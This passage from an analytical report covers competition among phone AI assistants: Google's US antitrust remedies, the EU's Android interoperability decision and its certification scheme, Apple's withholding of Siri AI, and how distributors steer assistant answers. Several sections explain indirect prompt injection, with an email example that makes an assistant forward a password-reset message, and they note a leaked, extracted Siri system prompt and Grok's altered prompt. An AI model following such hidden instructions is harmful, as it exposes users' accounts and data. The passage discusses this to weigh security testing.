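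A committee of five technical experts monitors compliance. It can interview Google's staff and inspect Google's source code, and it must investigate complaints from rivals. The judgment gives those rivals no other rights, so a company like Perplexity can report a forbidden condition, but only the Justice Department and the states can enforce the judgment.

### What the judgment leaves open

Google can still pay to make Gemini the default on every Samsung phone in the United States, as long as the contract ends within a year and the payment isn't tied to placement of other Google products. The judgment does not cap the price. It also bans Google from paying partners to refuse rival products, but this does little to help rivals compete for the default, because Samsung may preinstall ChatGPT next to Gemini but can make only one of them the default.

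Samsung will presumably keep accepting Google's money for each phone until another company offers more. Annual contracts and separate payments make it cheaper for a rival to bid for placement, but the rival still needs enough money to outbid Google. These requirements bind only Google, so OpenAI, Microsoft or another developer could sign a three-year exclusive deal with a phone maker without violating the judgment, although ordinary antitrust law would still apply.

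Google can also favour its own assistant in its own products. The enforcers had asked for a ban on self-preferencing, but the court found no legal or factual basis for one, partly because the enforcers had never argued that Google broke the law in this way. The distribution clauses do not require Google to give another assistant the features that Gemini has on Android, even on a phone whose maker has given up Google's payment to make that assistant the default.

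### Why the court refused stronger remedies

The enforcers had asked for a complete ban on payments for placing Search, Chrome and AI products. Mehta refused mainly because phone makers, carriers and browser developers depend on Google's money. He concluded that losing it would almost certainly cause them substantial and in some cases "crippling" harm, and also hurt related markets and consumers.

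A ban might also have helped Google. Since most people choose Google when asked, some partners might keep it as the default without payment, and Google would save billions of dollars. Other partners might sell the position to Microsoft instead.

The court also refused to make Google sell Chrome, or to require it to sell Android if other remedies failed. Mehta wrote that the enforcers had "overreached", because Google had not used either product to impose the illegal restrictions. He also declined to order choice screens. He found no proof that they increase competition between search engines, and said courts should avoid dictating how companies design products.

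Generative AI made the judge more cautious. In September 2025 he wrote that tens of millions of people were using chatbots to find information they would once have searched for, and that the technology might yet change the market. He found that chatbots were not close to replacing search engines and that no rival had taken search market share from Google. But Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case* quotes him as saying that investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI products that threatened traditional search. Rivals with that much capital might be able to outbid Google for a default, which Microsoft's Bing had never done.

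Part of that forecast has held up well, since ChatGPT is now a large competitor for people's questions. But its growth is weak evidence about whether competition for paid placement works, because most of its users came to it without a placement deal. Annual bidding does little to help a newer or poorer developer that can't afford to bid, even if its assistant is better than Gemini.

Cloudwards quotes Mehta as "prepared to revisit a payment ban (or a lesser remedy)" if the other measures do not substantially restore competition. In December he again said he had rejected the ban "for now".

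### Google's case and the appeals

Google says it won its position with a better product. "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," it argues in a brief quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). At the remedies stage, it argued that it had already removed the exclusionary terms from its contracts, that AI was highly competitive, and that further limits would handicap Gemini against companies free of them. It also claimed that Microsoft made distribution of its Copilot assistant conditional on other products. Mehta found no evidence for the claim about Microsoft beyond the statement of Google's lawyer. Even if it were true, he wrote, the remedies exist to let others compete, not to keep Google level with them.

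The enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the finding that Google broke the law but reverse the decision letting it keep sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states argue that without a ban, Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

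The states' argument is somewhat persuasive for AI, because Google can use its search profits to pay for Gemini's placement, and annual contracts don't remove that advantage. But the argument doesn't address Mehta's concern about the partners who would lose those payments, and Google's wealth matters less against OpenAI, which has access to capital, than it did against DuckDuckGo.

Both sides have asked the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to hear the case quickly. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that they requested argument as soon as 9 December 2026, so the court had not yet heard the case by 5 December. Google and the enforcers are still fighting in Mehta's court over how to apply the remedies. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google complained in October that the enforcers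 wanted measures beyond his order.

The rules on Gemini exist only as a remedy for Google's conduct in search, so they will lose their basis if Google gets the finding that it broke the law overturned. If the enforcers win on payments, the effect on AI will depend on how the appeals court words its decision. The ban they sought at trial covered AI products, but the public argument on appeal has centred on search.

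### ChatGPT on the iPhone

In August 2025, Elon Musk's companies X Corp and xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas over Apple's decision to build ChatGPT into the iPhone's operating system. They sought billions of dollars, according to *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed* (Constantin, 2026). xAI is now called SpaceXAI.

X Corp and SpaceXAI accused Apple and OpenAI of conspiring to monopolise the markets for smartphones and AI chatbots. Claims Journal's *Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI Resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026) reports that they claimed Apple had illegally shut out rivals by making ChatGPT the exclusive outside chatbot in Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. They also accused Apple of favouring ChatGPT over Grok in the App Store's rankings. Building in ChatGPT gives it a place that no downloaded app can occupy, while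 rankings affect whether people find and install the alternatives.

Apple and OpenAI denied the claims and said their arrangement was never exclusive. Apple's use of only one chatbot in a set of features doesn't prove that it promised to keep others out, since a company may start with one partner. The Google ruling shows that a court can look past the wording of a contract and find it exclusive in practice. But xAI would still have to show that the arrangement closed off enough of the market to harm competition, and iPhone owners could download Grok throughout.

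On 14 September 2026, Musk's companies moved to drop their claims against Apple and keep those against OpenAI, without disclosing the settlement terms. OpenAI demanded to see the settlement, arguing that it might undermine the remaining claims, so the judge ordered Musk's companies and Apple to show it to him privately, according to Law360's *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms*. He then ruled that OpenAI could not see it because it was not relevant to the remaining claims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*.

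A jury in Fort Worth will hear the rest of the case in March 2027 before Judge Mark Pittman, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters. The trial will decide whether OpenAI broke the law by accepting a privileged place on the phone. Apple, which granted that place, will no longer be a defendant, so a verdict against OpenAI would not directly require Apple to admit Grok or change its rankings.

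In Europe, the Digital Markets Act offers another route, although the Commission has yet to designate any assistant under it. In March 2026, European commercial broadcasters asked the Commission to designate assistants including Siri. Constantin notes that they relied on a provision for services below the Act's usual user thresholds, which the Commission had already used to designate the iPad's operating system. Designating Siri would place duties on Apple without a trial over whether its deal with OpenAI was exclusive.

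## What operating systems let outside assistants hear, see and do

A default position is worth much less to an assistant that can't hear its wake word or operate other apps. The American judgment against Google doesn't address this problem. In the EU, Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act imposes a duty of interoperability, which requires gatekeepers to let outside services use the same device and operating-system features as their own. On Android, this means outside assistants must be able to use the features that Gemini uses.

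The article doesn't list specific features, so the Commission used specification proceedings to set out what Google has to do. It opened the case on 27 January 2026, published draft measures three months later and adopted the final ones on 16 July. The measures are legally binding, but specification proceedings cannot end in a fine, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). To fine Google for ignoring the measures, the Commission would have to open a separate investigation.

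The decision covers eleven features, which the Commission groups by what an assistant needs: invocation (a way for the user to start it), context, actions and computing resources.

| Need | Feature | What it lets an assistant do | May Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button or navigation bar | Open on top of whatever the user is looking at | No |
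| Invocation | Always-on wake word | Answer to its own name when the screen is off | No |
| Context | Central access to apps' stored data | Search data from many apps in one place | Yes |
| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Offer help before the user asks | Yes |
| Context | Ambient data | Follow live input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Actions | Structured on-device integration | Use functions that other apps offer, such as "send a message" | Yes |
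| Actions | Screen automation | Operate an app as a person would | Yes |
| Actions | System integration | Change the phone's settings | Yes |
| Resources | Android's own on-device models | Use models that come with the phone | No |
| Resources | Outside on-device models | Install and run other models on the phone | No |
| Resources | Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

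Google must provide all eleven features free of charge on Android phones from every manufacturer, and it can't leave the work to them. Whenever its own services get a new function within one of these features, rivals must get it at the same time. Access also can't depend on being the default assistant. A user could keep Gemini as the default and still let Claude read the screen, so a developer that loses the bidding for the default would still have access to these functions.

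Google did allow outside assistants on Android. Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), who run Android security at Google, write in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* that tens of millions of people use ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and similar services on Android every day. They add that phone makers vet some outside assistants and then build them more deeply into their devices. The restrictions fell mainly on assistants that users install themselves.

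### Starting an assistant

A long press on the navigation bar opens Gemini or Circle to Search, a Google tool for looking up something on the screen. Beebom's *EU could soon force Google to share its most powerful Android AI* reports that the shortcut also lets Gemini read what is on the screen, and that outside developers did not have equal access to that information. Under the decision, Google can no longer reserve the shortcut for its own services, and users will be able to use it to open another company's service.

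Wake words require more technical work because the low-power chip that detects "Hey Google" must also detect other phrases. Google must let developers register a sound model of their own wake word and store it on the phone, as the legal scholar Alba Ribera Martínez explains in Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026). The wake word must work with the display off and in battery-saving mode, so that people can use it while driving or cooking. The rule applies only to phones that already have the necessary chip.

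Google must put most of the measures in place with Android 18, the next major release, and by 1 August 2027 at the latest. But it has until Android 19, or 1 August 2028 at the latest, to let several wake words work at once. Until then, users may have to choose between "Hey Google" and a rival's phrase. During that year, assistants could compete for spoken requests much as they would compete to be a single default, except that users would have to set up the alternative themselves.

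### Seeing what the user sees

To say when a user's flight lands, an assistant has to find the booking. Android has a shared index called AppSearch, where apps can store data on the phone, and Google's services can search all of it in one place. Beebom reports that only the phone's default assistant had permission to search it. A rival therefore had to arrange access with each app separately. The decision lets other assistants search the index too, but only for data that both the app and the user have chosen to share, so a messaging company can still withhold its users' chats.

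Google's Magic Cue uses such data to make suggestions before the user asks. If a friend sends a message asking about a flight, for example, the phone can show the flight number from an email. To offer something similar, a rival needs information such as the phone's location and what is on the screen, the processing power to interpret it, and a place on the screen to display suggestions. The Commission treats these as one feature, context-aware intelligence, because the information is little use to a rival that can't process it or show the result.

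Ambient data is a live stream from the phone's sensors that lets an assistant recognise a sound, identify an object in front of the camera or guide someone through an unfamiliar menu. According to the European Commission, outside assistants will have the same access to it as Google, under the same conditions for getting users' consent and telling them what is happening. Google may not require certification for this feature, although it is among the most intrusive of the eleven.

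### Acting in other apps

Android gives an assistant two ways to use another app. The more structured one is App Functions, which lets an app's developer list tasks that an assistant may request directly, such as creating a note or scheduling a meeting. Google must make eight of its own apps available through channels of this kind: Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Maps, YouTube, Messages and Phone. Without access to these apps, a rival assistant would be of little help to the many people who use Google for email and appointments.

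When an app offers no such functions, an assistant can use screen automation, as Gemini does when it orders dinner from DoorDash. Gemini does this through an Android system called Computer Control, which only Google's services could use. Under the decision, ChatGPT or Claude could open a shopping-list app in a virtual window, read the list, and fill a basket in a supermarket's app while the user does something else.

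In its explanation, the Commission says that the app's developer and the user both decide which tasks to open through App Functions. For screen automation, it mentions only the user's consent. This difference could matter to a company like DoorDash, which might welcome orders from Gemini but not from an assistant that first compares DoorDash's prices with those of Uber Eats.

System integration covers the phone's own controls, such as brightness, Bluetooth and "do not disturb" mode. People expect a phone's assistant to handle even simple tasks such as pausing their music.

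### Models and processing time

An on-device model runs on the phone instead of a remote server, so it responds quickly, works offline and can keep personal data on the phone. Android comes with small Google models called Gemini Nano, which can summarise text, proofread and recognise speech. Outside apps could already use these models, and the decision adds a guarantee that the models will perform as well for those apps as for Google's.

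Developers will also be able to install their own models, run them under the same hardware conditions as Google's and share them with other apps. The one exception Ribera Martínez notes is that Google can withhold functions that only Android's internal components use.

An assistant also needs to run in the background to complete errands. If it stops whenever its user opens another app, it cannot finish filling a supermarket basket. Phones limit what apps can do in the background, partly to save the battery. Google can keep rules about this, but they must be transparent and objective, and must give outside apps the same access as Google's own.

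Ribera Martínez argues that a gap at any one of these stages, from invocation to resources, makes fair competition unrealistic. That seems too strong for writing or answering questions, where ChatGPT has the largest audience even though it lacks most of these features. The argument is more convincing for errands, since a user whose assistant can read a shopping list but cannot operate the supermarket's app still has to place the order.

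### Who decides which assistants are safe

The April draft, set out in the European Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android*, would have given all apps equal access. The final decision lets Google reserve five restricted features, marked "Yes" in the table, for services that meet certain standards of privacy, security and integrity. The five include every way of acting in other apps, and Ribera Martínez points out that they are almost exactly the features a rival needs most.

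Google must publish draft terms for the scheme by 1 February 2027 so that other companies and the Commission can comment. It must publish the final terms by 1 May 2027 and accept applications from that day. Each assessment may take no more than four weeks, so a developer that applies on the first day should have an answer by 29 May, two months before the features have to be ready.

The decision describes the conditions Google may set, several of which Ribera Martínez quotes. An assistant must have "advanced reasoning capabilities" that allow it to interpret and act on what the user wants. It must also be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", meaning the dangers that arise when an AI system takes actions instead of only producing text. Its developer must keep up with newly discovered vulnerabilities and have procedures for assessing how well the assistant resists them.

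Indirect prompt injection is the best-known risk of AI agents. An attacker hides instructions in an email or a web page, and an assistant that reads it follows them as if they came from the user. For example, an assistant asked to summarize the day's email could forward a password-reset message to a stranger. The attack does more damage if the assistant can operate every app on the phone, so it makes sense to test an assistant's resistance to it before granting screen automation.

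Requiring advanced reasoning is a stranger condition for a safety check. An assistant that could only add items to a shopping list would be less dangerous than ChatGPT, but it might fail the check for lacking advanced reasoning. Services that don't use AI can apply through a separate process.

The conditions also leave Google to decide what counts as passing. Suppose it sends each assistant 1,000 emails that contain hidden instructions. Engineers could reasonably disagree about whether an assistant that obeys the instructions in five emails is safe enough, and the answer might determine whether Claude can order groceries. No established standard settles the question. The European standards body ETSI published baseline security requirements for AI in December 2025, but Kleidermacher and Liderman note, as a reason for caution, that these don't yet cover the particular threats to agents. Google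 will therefore have to set much of the test that its own competitors must pass.

Google's conditions must be objective and non-discriminatory, and it may not add commercial requirements. A limit of five failures would be hard to defend if Gemini failed ten times, so the Commission could check the terms by running the same test on Gemini.

#### Certifiers and appeals

Google will share the assessments with independent certifiers, but it approves the certifiers, can revoke certifications and appoints the body that hears appeals, according to Ribera Martínez. A developer whose assistant Google rejects can also complain to the Commission, which is supervising the scheme, but that could take far longer than four weeks.

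Kleidermacher and Liderman have the opposite complaint, that an app could get access through an outside certifier "without any oversight by Google or device manufacturers". This is hard to reconcile with Google's power to approve certifiers and revoke their certificates. Their real objection seems to be that Google couldn't review each application before a certifier admits the app. They want certifiers to inform Google's evaluations and Google to make the final decision. That would put the company with the most information about attacks on Android in charge, but it would also remove the main check on how that company treats its competitors.

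#### Suspending a competitor

Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant's access to the restricted features, but only if it has a consistent body of evidence that the assistant has been doing things that can cause serious and immediate harm to users.

There are good reasons for such a power. If researchers discovered that a hidden instruction could make a popular assistant send out its users' private photos, Google could stop the assistant from operating other apps that same day, whereas a formal investigation by the Commission would be much too slow. Google could also use the power to stop ChatGPT from ordering presents just before Christmas, while Gemini carried on. Google's reputation suffers if it reacts too late to a real attack, but it may gain users for Gemini if it suspends a rival too readily.

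Ribera Martínez objects that the decision doesn't say how strong or conclusive the evidence must be, and leaves Google to gather it. She compares the power to suspend assistants with Play Protect, Google's system for detecting and disabling harmful Android apps, which she says has a record of false alarms. So Google could suspend a safe assistant by mistake, even without meaning to harm a competitor. How much this harms the developer depends on how quickly someone outside Google can review the suspension.

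The suspension covers only the restricted features. An assistant that loses screen automation could keep its wake word and live access to the microphone and camera if the user still consents. The power to suspend is therefore well suited to stopping an assistant that spends money without permission, but much less suited to stopping one that eavesdrops.

### How well the measures answer the critics

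In the paper for Bruegel (2026), written before the final decision, Scott Morton argues that Europe needs regulation to guarantee rivals the same access to the operating system as the gatekeeper's own assistant. Antitrust cases can take a decade to produce remedies, and by then one assistant might have all the users. The timetable partly supports this argument. The main deadline comes eighteen months after the start of the Android case, which is quick for competition law but a long time in AI, and Gemini will have most of these features to itself throughout.

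The Commission's own earlier decision on Apple is the strongest evidence for Ribera Martínez's complaint that certification returns discretion to Google. In March 2025, the Commission told Apple how to open iOS to other companies' connected devices, such as headphones and watches. It wrote that the choice of who benefits from Article 6(7) "cannot be left to the discretion of the gatekeeper". The article lets a gatekeeper take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the integrity of its system. In the Apple case, the Commission said that lawmakers had considered and rejected adding security and data protection as justifications. But it now allows Google to set standards for privacy and security as well as integrity.

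Ribera Martínez thinks the most likely explanation is that the Commission sees AI agents as a different kind of risk from headphones. That view would be sensible, since an agent could empty a user's bank account, but it would still conflict with the 2025 reasoning. She doesn't always want the Commission to go further. In Wolters Kluwer's *All for one and one for none*, about the April draft, she argued that using the Digital Markets Act to tackle AI directly would cause more problems than it solved.

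#### The security objections

Kleidermacher and Liderman's most serious objection concerns the features outside the certification scheme. They say that giving any unvetted app "continuous, hidden background access to microphones and screens" is exactly what malware makers want. The word "hidden" overstates the risk, because outside services must meet the same conditions for consent and awareness as Google's. A phone that shows users when Gemini is listening can do the same for other assistants.

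However, consent is weak protection against fraud, because a scammer who has persuaded someone to install an app can also persuade them to press "allow". The certification scheme doesn't prevent this for ambient data. Kleidermacher and Liderman say the decision also requires Google to let users bypass certification and grant even screen automation to any app, though the Commission's explanation doesn't mention a bypass. If it works as they say, it would limit Google's power over its rivals, because determined users could still give a rejected assistant full access. It would also help scammers, who could persuade users to give a malicious app the same access.

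They also cite a Global Anti-Scam Alliance estimate that people lost $442 billion to scams in one year. This is less relevant because it shows that phones are attractive targets but not how much an outside assistant would add to the losses. Twelve outside security experts signed the article. Several work for companies that test or certify products, which might get business from a certification scheme. Prompt injection is a real danger, but it threatens Gemini as well, so it is a reason to test every assistant rather than to trust Google's.

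The testing company DEKRA, which Kleidermacher and Liderman quote, sees a direct conflict between the Digital Markets Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law that requires manufacturers to make products secure by design and by default. It says the Cyber Resilience Act is meant to minimize a device's exposure to attack, while the Digital Markets Act is meant to open the device up. The Commission answers that the Cyber Resilience Act and European data protection law continue to apply. A feature that stays off until the user turns it on may well satisfy both acts, but Google and its certifiers will have to work out the details.

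Apple sided with Google, although the two compete. Apple (2026) warned in its response to the draft measures that voice activation could lead to accidental or unauthorised recording, and that access to data and control of apps would create further risks. The final decision partly addresses the risks from data access and app control, because Google can now require certification for most of those features. It does less about accidental recording, because wake words remain outside the certification scheme and a phone that listens for several phrases has more chances to mishear one. Apple was also defending its own interests, since Article 6(7) applies to the iPhone too.

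The International Center for Law & Economics, an American think tank, raised similar security concerns about the draft. It also argued that Android's exclusive features help Google compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that forcing Google to share them could weaken that competition. This argument has some force, since ChatGPT has the larger audience and Google will get no head start from a new function if rivals receive it on the same day. But Google would still have reasons to invent new functions, because they make Android phones more attractive than iPhones. And if an assistant wins because its rivals can't use the phone properly, its success isn't evidence that it is better.

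#### Checking what Google has built

Equal access is difficult to verify from outside. The draft required Google to provide particular application programming interfaces (APIs), which are documented ways for one program to use another. A rival can test whether an API works as documented. For wake words and actions in other apps, the final decision mostly describes the result Google must achieve. Ribera Martínez expects this to make enforcement harder, because the Commission will have to test whether outside assistants work as well as Gemini. However, the looser wording also prevents Google from escaping its duty by replacing an interface listed in the decision with a new one that isn't listed.

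The Commission also weakened the rules on publishing Google's progress. The draft called for public versions of five kinds of report, including monthly ones. Google now has to supply a publishable version of only the final report on each feature, and of the others if the Commission asks. Ribera Martínez explains why this matters using an old distinction from political science, between a regulator looking for violations itself and relying on others to report them. Rivals are good at reporting violations because they notice quickly when something doesn't work, but they can't do it as well if they don't know what Google has promised to build.

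### Google's appeal

On 29 September 2026, Google announced that it had appealed against the Android decision and another that requires it to share search data. Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports that Google filed the appeals at the EU's General Court in Luxembourg. Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director for competition, said the decisions would "weaken vital security protections on Android", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. Google also argues that Android is already open to other companies' services.

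An appeal doesn't suspend a Commission decision unless the court orders a suspension. Without such an order, Google still has to publish its draft certification terms by February 2027, probably long before the judges rule. By the time of the ruling, rivals may have built products around the new features, which would make a victory for Google more disruptive than it would be today.

### Why Europeans lack Siri AI on their iPhones

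Apple has responded to Article 6(7) by withholding its own product. On 8 June 2026, it presented Siri AI, a much more capable version of its assistant, and said that, because of the Digital Markets Act, iPhones and iPads in the EU would not get it with that year's new operating systems. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* said Siri AI would still come to Macs and the Vision Pro headset in Europe. The Act's duties apply to the iPhone's and iPad's operating systems, but not to those of the Mac or the headset.

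Apple said that the Commission's "extreme interpretation" of the law would force it to give any assistant direct access to users' data without essential protections. In *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, Chan (2026) reports that Apple claimed to have designed a solution that it would introduce gradually over 18 months, and that the Commission rejected it. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the Commission, replied that Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption. He said the decision to withhold Siri AI was "Apple's and Apple's only" because nothing in the Act prevents a company from introducing new products.

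Both accounts can be accurate. The Act doesn't ban Siri AI, but if Apple gives its own assistant deep access to European iPhones, it has to offer rivals the same features. Apple can avoid that by giving the features to nobody. This treats assistants equally in a sense, but European users get fewer functions, and ChatGPT and Gemini get no better access to those users' iPhones than before.

Regnier also argued that during an exemption no other assistant would have had an equal chance with iPhone users. The objection is fair, although Android users face a similar delay, because Google has more than a year from the July decision to open its features and Gemini can keep its advantage in the meantime. But Google has a binding deadline, whereas the Commission had made no comparable decision on how Apple should open Siri AI's features.

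Some observers doubt that regulation was Apple's only reason for withholding Siri AI from iPhones in the EU. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) calls regulation a pretext and suggests that the assistant wasn't finished, since the test version still lacked many languages, including German. It adds that Apple could have released the assistant in Europe without certain extras, as Google does with Gemini. But an unfinished product doesn't explain why Macs got it. *Siri AI* (Aymeric, 2026) reports that the assistant was already answering in French on Macs sold in Europe in October, while it remained locked on iPhones. It also cites a Bloomberg report that Apple had used the absence to pressure Brussels.

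The two sides have since become more conciliatory. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, discussed the matter by video on 30 June, according to *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (Stanciuc, 2026). In October, Apple announced the HomeView, a tablet with a speaker that it does not plan to offer in the EU for now. In the small print, Apple said it was working constructively with the EU to find a way forward, according to *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU* (Schwuchow, 2026).

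On 2 November, mobiFlip reported that a German journalist who had attended an Apple event said the outlook was better than the small print suggested. mobiFlip guessed that Siri AI would reach European iPhones in spring 2027 with iOS 27.5, but Apple had not announced a date.

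## How distributors change what an assistant says and does

Apple can change Siri's answer to a question without training a model. It can send the question to another model, rewrite the system prompt, offer the model different tools, supply different personal data, or filter the question or the answer. It can also change any of these in an update. Other companies that build an assistant into a phone have similar control, and users see very little of it.

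Siri AI is an unusually well-documented case because Apple has explained how its parts fit together and outsiders have extracted some of its instructions. Its models come partly from Google.

### One request through six settings

Suppose a parent says to an iPhone, "My daughter has a fever. How much paracetamol can she have? And remind me to check on her in four hours."

When a parent asks Siri about a dose, Apple's System Orchestrator software first selects the model that will handle the question. In 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI*, Federighi, who runs software engineering at Apple, explains that models on the phone handle some requests, while harder ones go to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for running models on servers without storing users' data. A stronger model is more likely to get the dose right. Apple reports that its graders'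 overall satisfaction with text answers was about 10% higher for its best server model than for its standard one. Apple could save money by sending more questions to the weaker model while the parent still used Siri.

The chosen model also receives the system prompt. Cassinelli's *Read The Siri AI System Prompt For Yourself* quotes the opening of a leaked copy that would fill more than 30 printed pages. Under these instructions, Siri should cite sources, admit when it can't find something and correct users' factual errors plainly. So if the parent insisted that a double dose was safe, Siri should disagree. Apple could delete that line, or add one that forbids Siri to discuss doses, and the next parent would get a different answer from the same model.

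The leak is probably genuine. *siri_prompt.md* (julianschiavo, 2026), posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, has the same opening, and Notebookcheck reports that the analyst Max Weinbach shared instructions from a test version of iOS 27. But the copies could all come from one extraction, and Apple may have edited the prompt before releasing Siri AI.

A short instruction in a system prompt can greatly change what an assistant says. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people on the social network X asked it about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. xAI both trained the model and ran the product, but a phone company that writes the system prompt for another company's model could change its answers in the same way.

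To set the reminder, the model has to request an action from what Apple calls the App Toolbox, which gives Siri access to functions inside apps. If Apple left out the reminder function, the parent would get advice about the fever but no reminder. Tools also affect the advice, because Siri uses Apple's own World Knowledge Service for current events and general knowledge. The sources this service returns could determine whether the dose comes from a hospital's website or a parenting blog.

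Personal data can make the answer more specific. Siri can search an index of content on the phone and read what is on the screen. If it found the girl's weight in a message from her doctor, it could work out a dose for her instead of giving a range for her age. The dose could be wrong if the weight was from last year. Apple decides which kinds of content Siri can search and has added more over time. *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps* (Lovejoy, 2026) reports that a July test version began to read data from other companies' apps, although the only examples anyone had found were the battery levels of electric cars.

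More data also creates more openings for prompt injection, which threatens both Siri and Android assistants, according to Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*.

Filters can act before or after the model. An input filter could stop the question about paracetamol from reaching it, while an output filter could replace the dose with advice to ring a doctor. Apple says it trains its models to handle sensitive content with care and also uses separate guardrail models for different languages. Its overview doesn't list the sensitive topics or report how often the guardrails block an answer. A parent whose question Siri refuses therefore can't tell whether the model declined or a filter blocked it. The same question might also get through in another language.

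A distributor can also add its own text to a conversation. MacRumors' *Siri AI Might Tell You to Take Breaks* (2026) describes a message in a test version of iOS 27 that would appear after several hours of conversation, suggesting a break and reminding the user that Siri isn't a person. Apple could show this message whichever model was answering.

Finally, an update can change all of the other settings at once. Apple can replace a server model without asking users to install anything. When it compared AFM 3 Cloud, its new standard server model, with the 2025 version, its graders preferred the new model's answer on 64.7% of text prompts and the old one's on 8.7%, so they had a preference on about 73% of prompts. They judged most of the changes to be improvements, but some users would have been better off with the old answers.

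### What Google contributed to Siri

On 12 January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration. They said in a joint statement (Google, 2026) that the next Apple Foundation Models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". Apple gave more detail in June, when it presented five models, two of which run on its devices and three on servers.

| Step | What the companies have said | What remains unclear |
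|---|---|---|
| Initial training | Apple built the models in collaboration with Google, using Google-designed chips | Whether any of them started as a copy of Gemini |
| Adaptation | Apple refined at least four models with Gemini's outputs | How much of Gemini's behaviour they kept |
| Hosting | Google's data centres host the most capable model; the others run on Apple's chips | Which Google data centres, and how much capacity Apple has |
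| Filtering | Apple uses its own safety categories and guardrail models | Whether Google can also restrict what Siri does |

The smaller on-device model, AFM 3 Core, has 3 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The larger, AFM 3 Core Advanced, has 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time so it can run on a phone. Apple's most capable devices use it for jobs such as dictation and more expressive speech. On the servers, AFM 3 Cloud processes most text requests, another model makes and edits images, and AFM 3 Cloud Pro handles complex reasoning and tasks that require several tools.

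#### Whose models they are

MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) quotes Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice-president for AI, as saying that Apple refined four of its new models "using outputs from Gemini frontier models". This is distillation, in which a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The new model can learn the stronger model's habits as well as its skills. For example, if Gemini answered every question about a fever by recommending a doctor, Apple's models might learn to do the same, unless Apple trained them differently afterwards.

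Federighi said that the amount of Google's assistant in Siri was "none". He explained that Apple doesn't use the models Google deploys to its own customers, the Gemini app's code or Google Search. This rules out Siri passing questions to the ordinary Gemini service, but not Apple having started from a version of Gemini and modified it. Apple says its models "shared a common initial foundation" before they were specialised, but doesn't say who made that foundation.

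According to 9to5Mac, Jason Cross of Macworld concluded that four of the models are custom versions of Gemini and that the fifth, Cloud Pro, is essentially Google's standard model, probably with different training data. His conclusion fits the January statement better than Federighi's "none" does, but he inferred it from the companies' wording. Subramanya said of Cloud Pro only that its quality is similar to that of Google's best models.

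The origin of the models matters because Android and iOS together run on almost every phone. Someone who doubts an answer from Gemini might check it with Siri and get the same mistake, because Siri's model learned it from Gemini. How often this happens is an open question. Apple's separate knowledge service, instructions and later training make the two assistants less alike.

#### Who controls the servers

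Cloud Pro runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres, but Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple keeps complete control of the software there. Before an iPhone trusts a server, it checks for cryptographic proof that the server is running software Apple has approved. If this works as described, the phone would refuse to use a server where Google had added a filter or rewritten Siri's prompt.

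Google helped Apple build the system. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), a post by two Google engineers, describes a serving platform that the two companies made together. Apple keeps a permanent record of the Google Cloud hardware involved and uses checks from at least two independent vendors for the most sensitive components. It also promised to publish the software for outside inspection, though it said in June that it would phase in the full protections over the summer. Scientific American pointed out at the time that, until outsiders could inspect this part of the system, users largely had to take Apple's word for its security.

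These checks mainly protect privacy. They can show that a server is running approved software that doesn't keep the parent's question, but Apple might still have approved a bad system prompt or an overcautious filter. Publishing the software could help researchers notice such problems if it included the prompt and the filters' settings.

#### What the contract might allow

Daring Fireball (2026), a blog about Apple, quotes a CNBC report that Apple declined to comment on the deal's terms. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* summarises press reports based on other sources. Bloomberg reported that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year, and the Financial Times reported that the deal was a cloud computing contract, not a licence. The reports also described a Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters, modified to run on Apple's servers. The companies did not confirm these details. According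 to InfoQ (2026), they also did not disclose the amount of computing capacity or the locations in Google's cloud.

The price is a poor guide to Siri's behaviour. It would be more useful to know whether Google can forbid certain uses, whether Apple has to adopt newer versions of Gemini's technology, and whether Apple could keep its current models if the partnership ended, but none of this is clear from the joint statement. If Google can impose conditions, it has some influence over what iPhones do even though Apple writes the prompts. If Apple can keep the models and train them further without Google, then Google has already had most of its influence.

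### Choosing another model inside Siri

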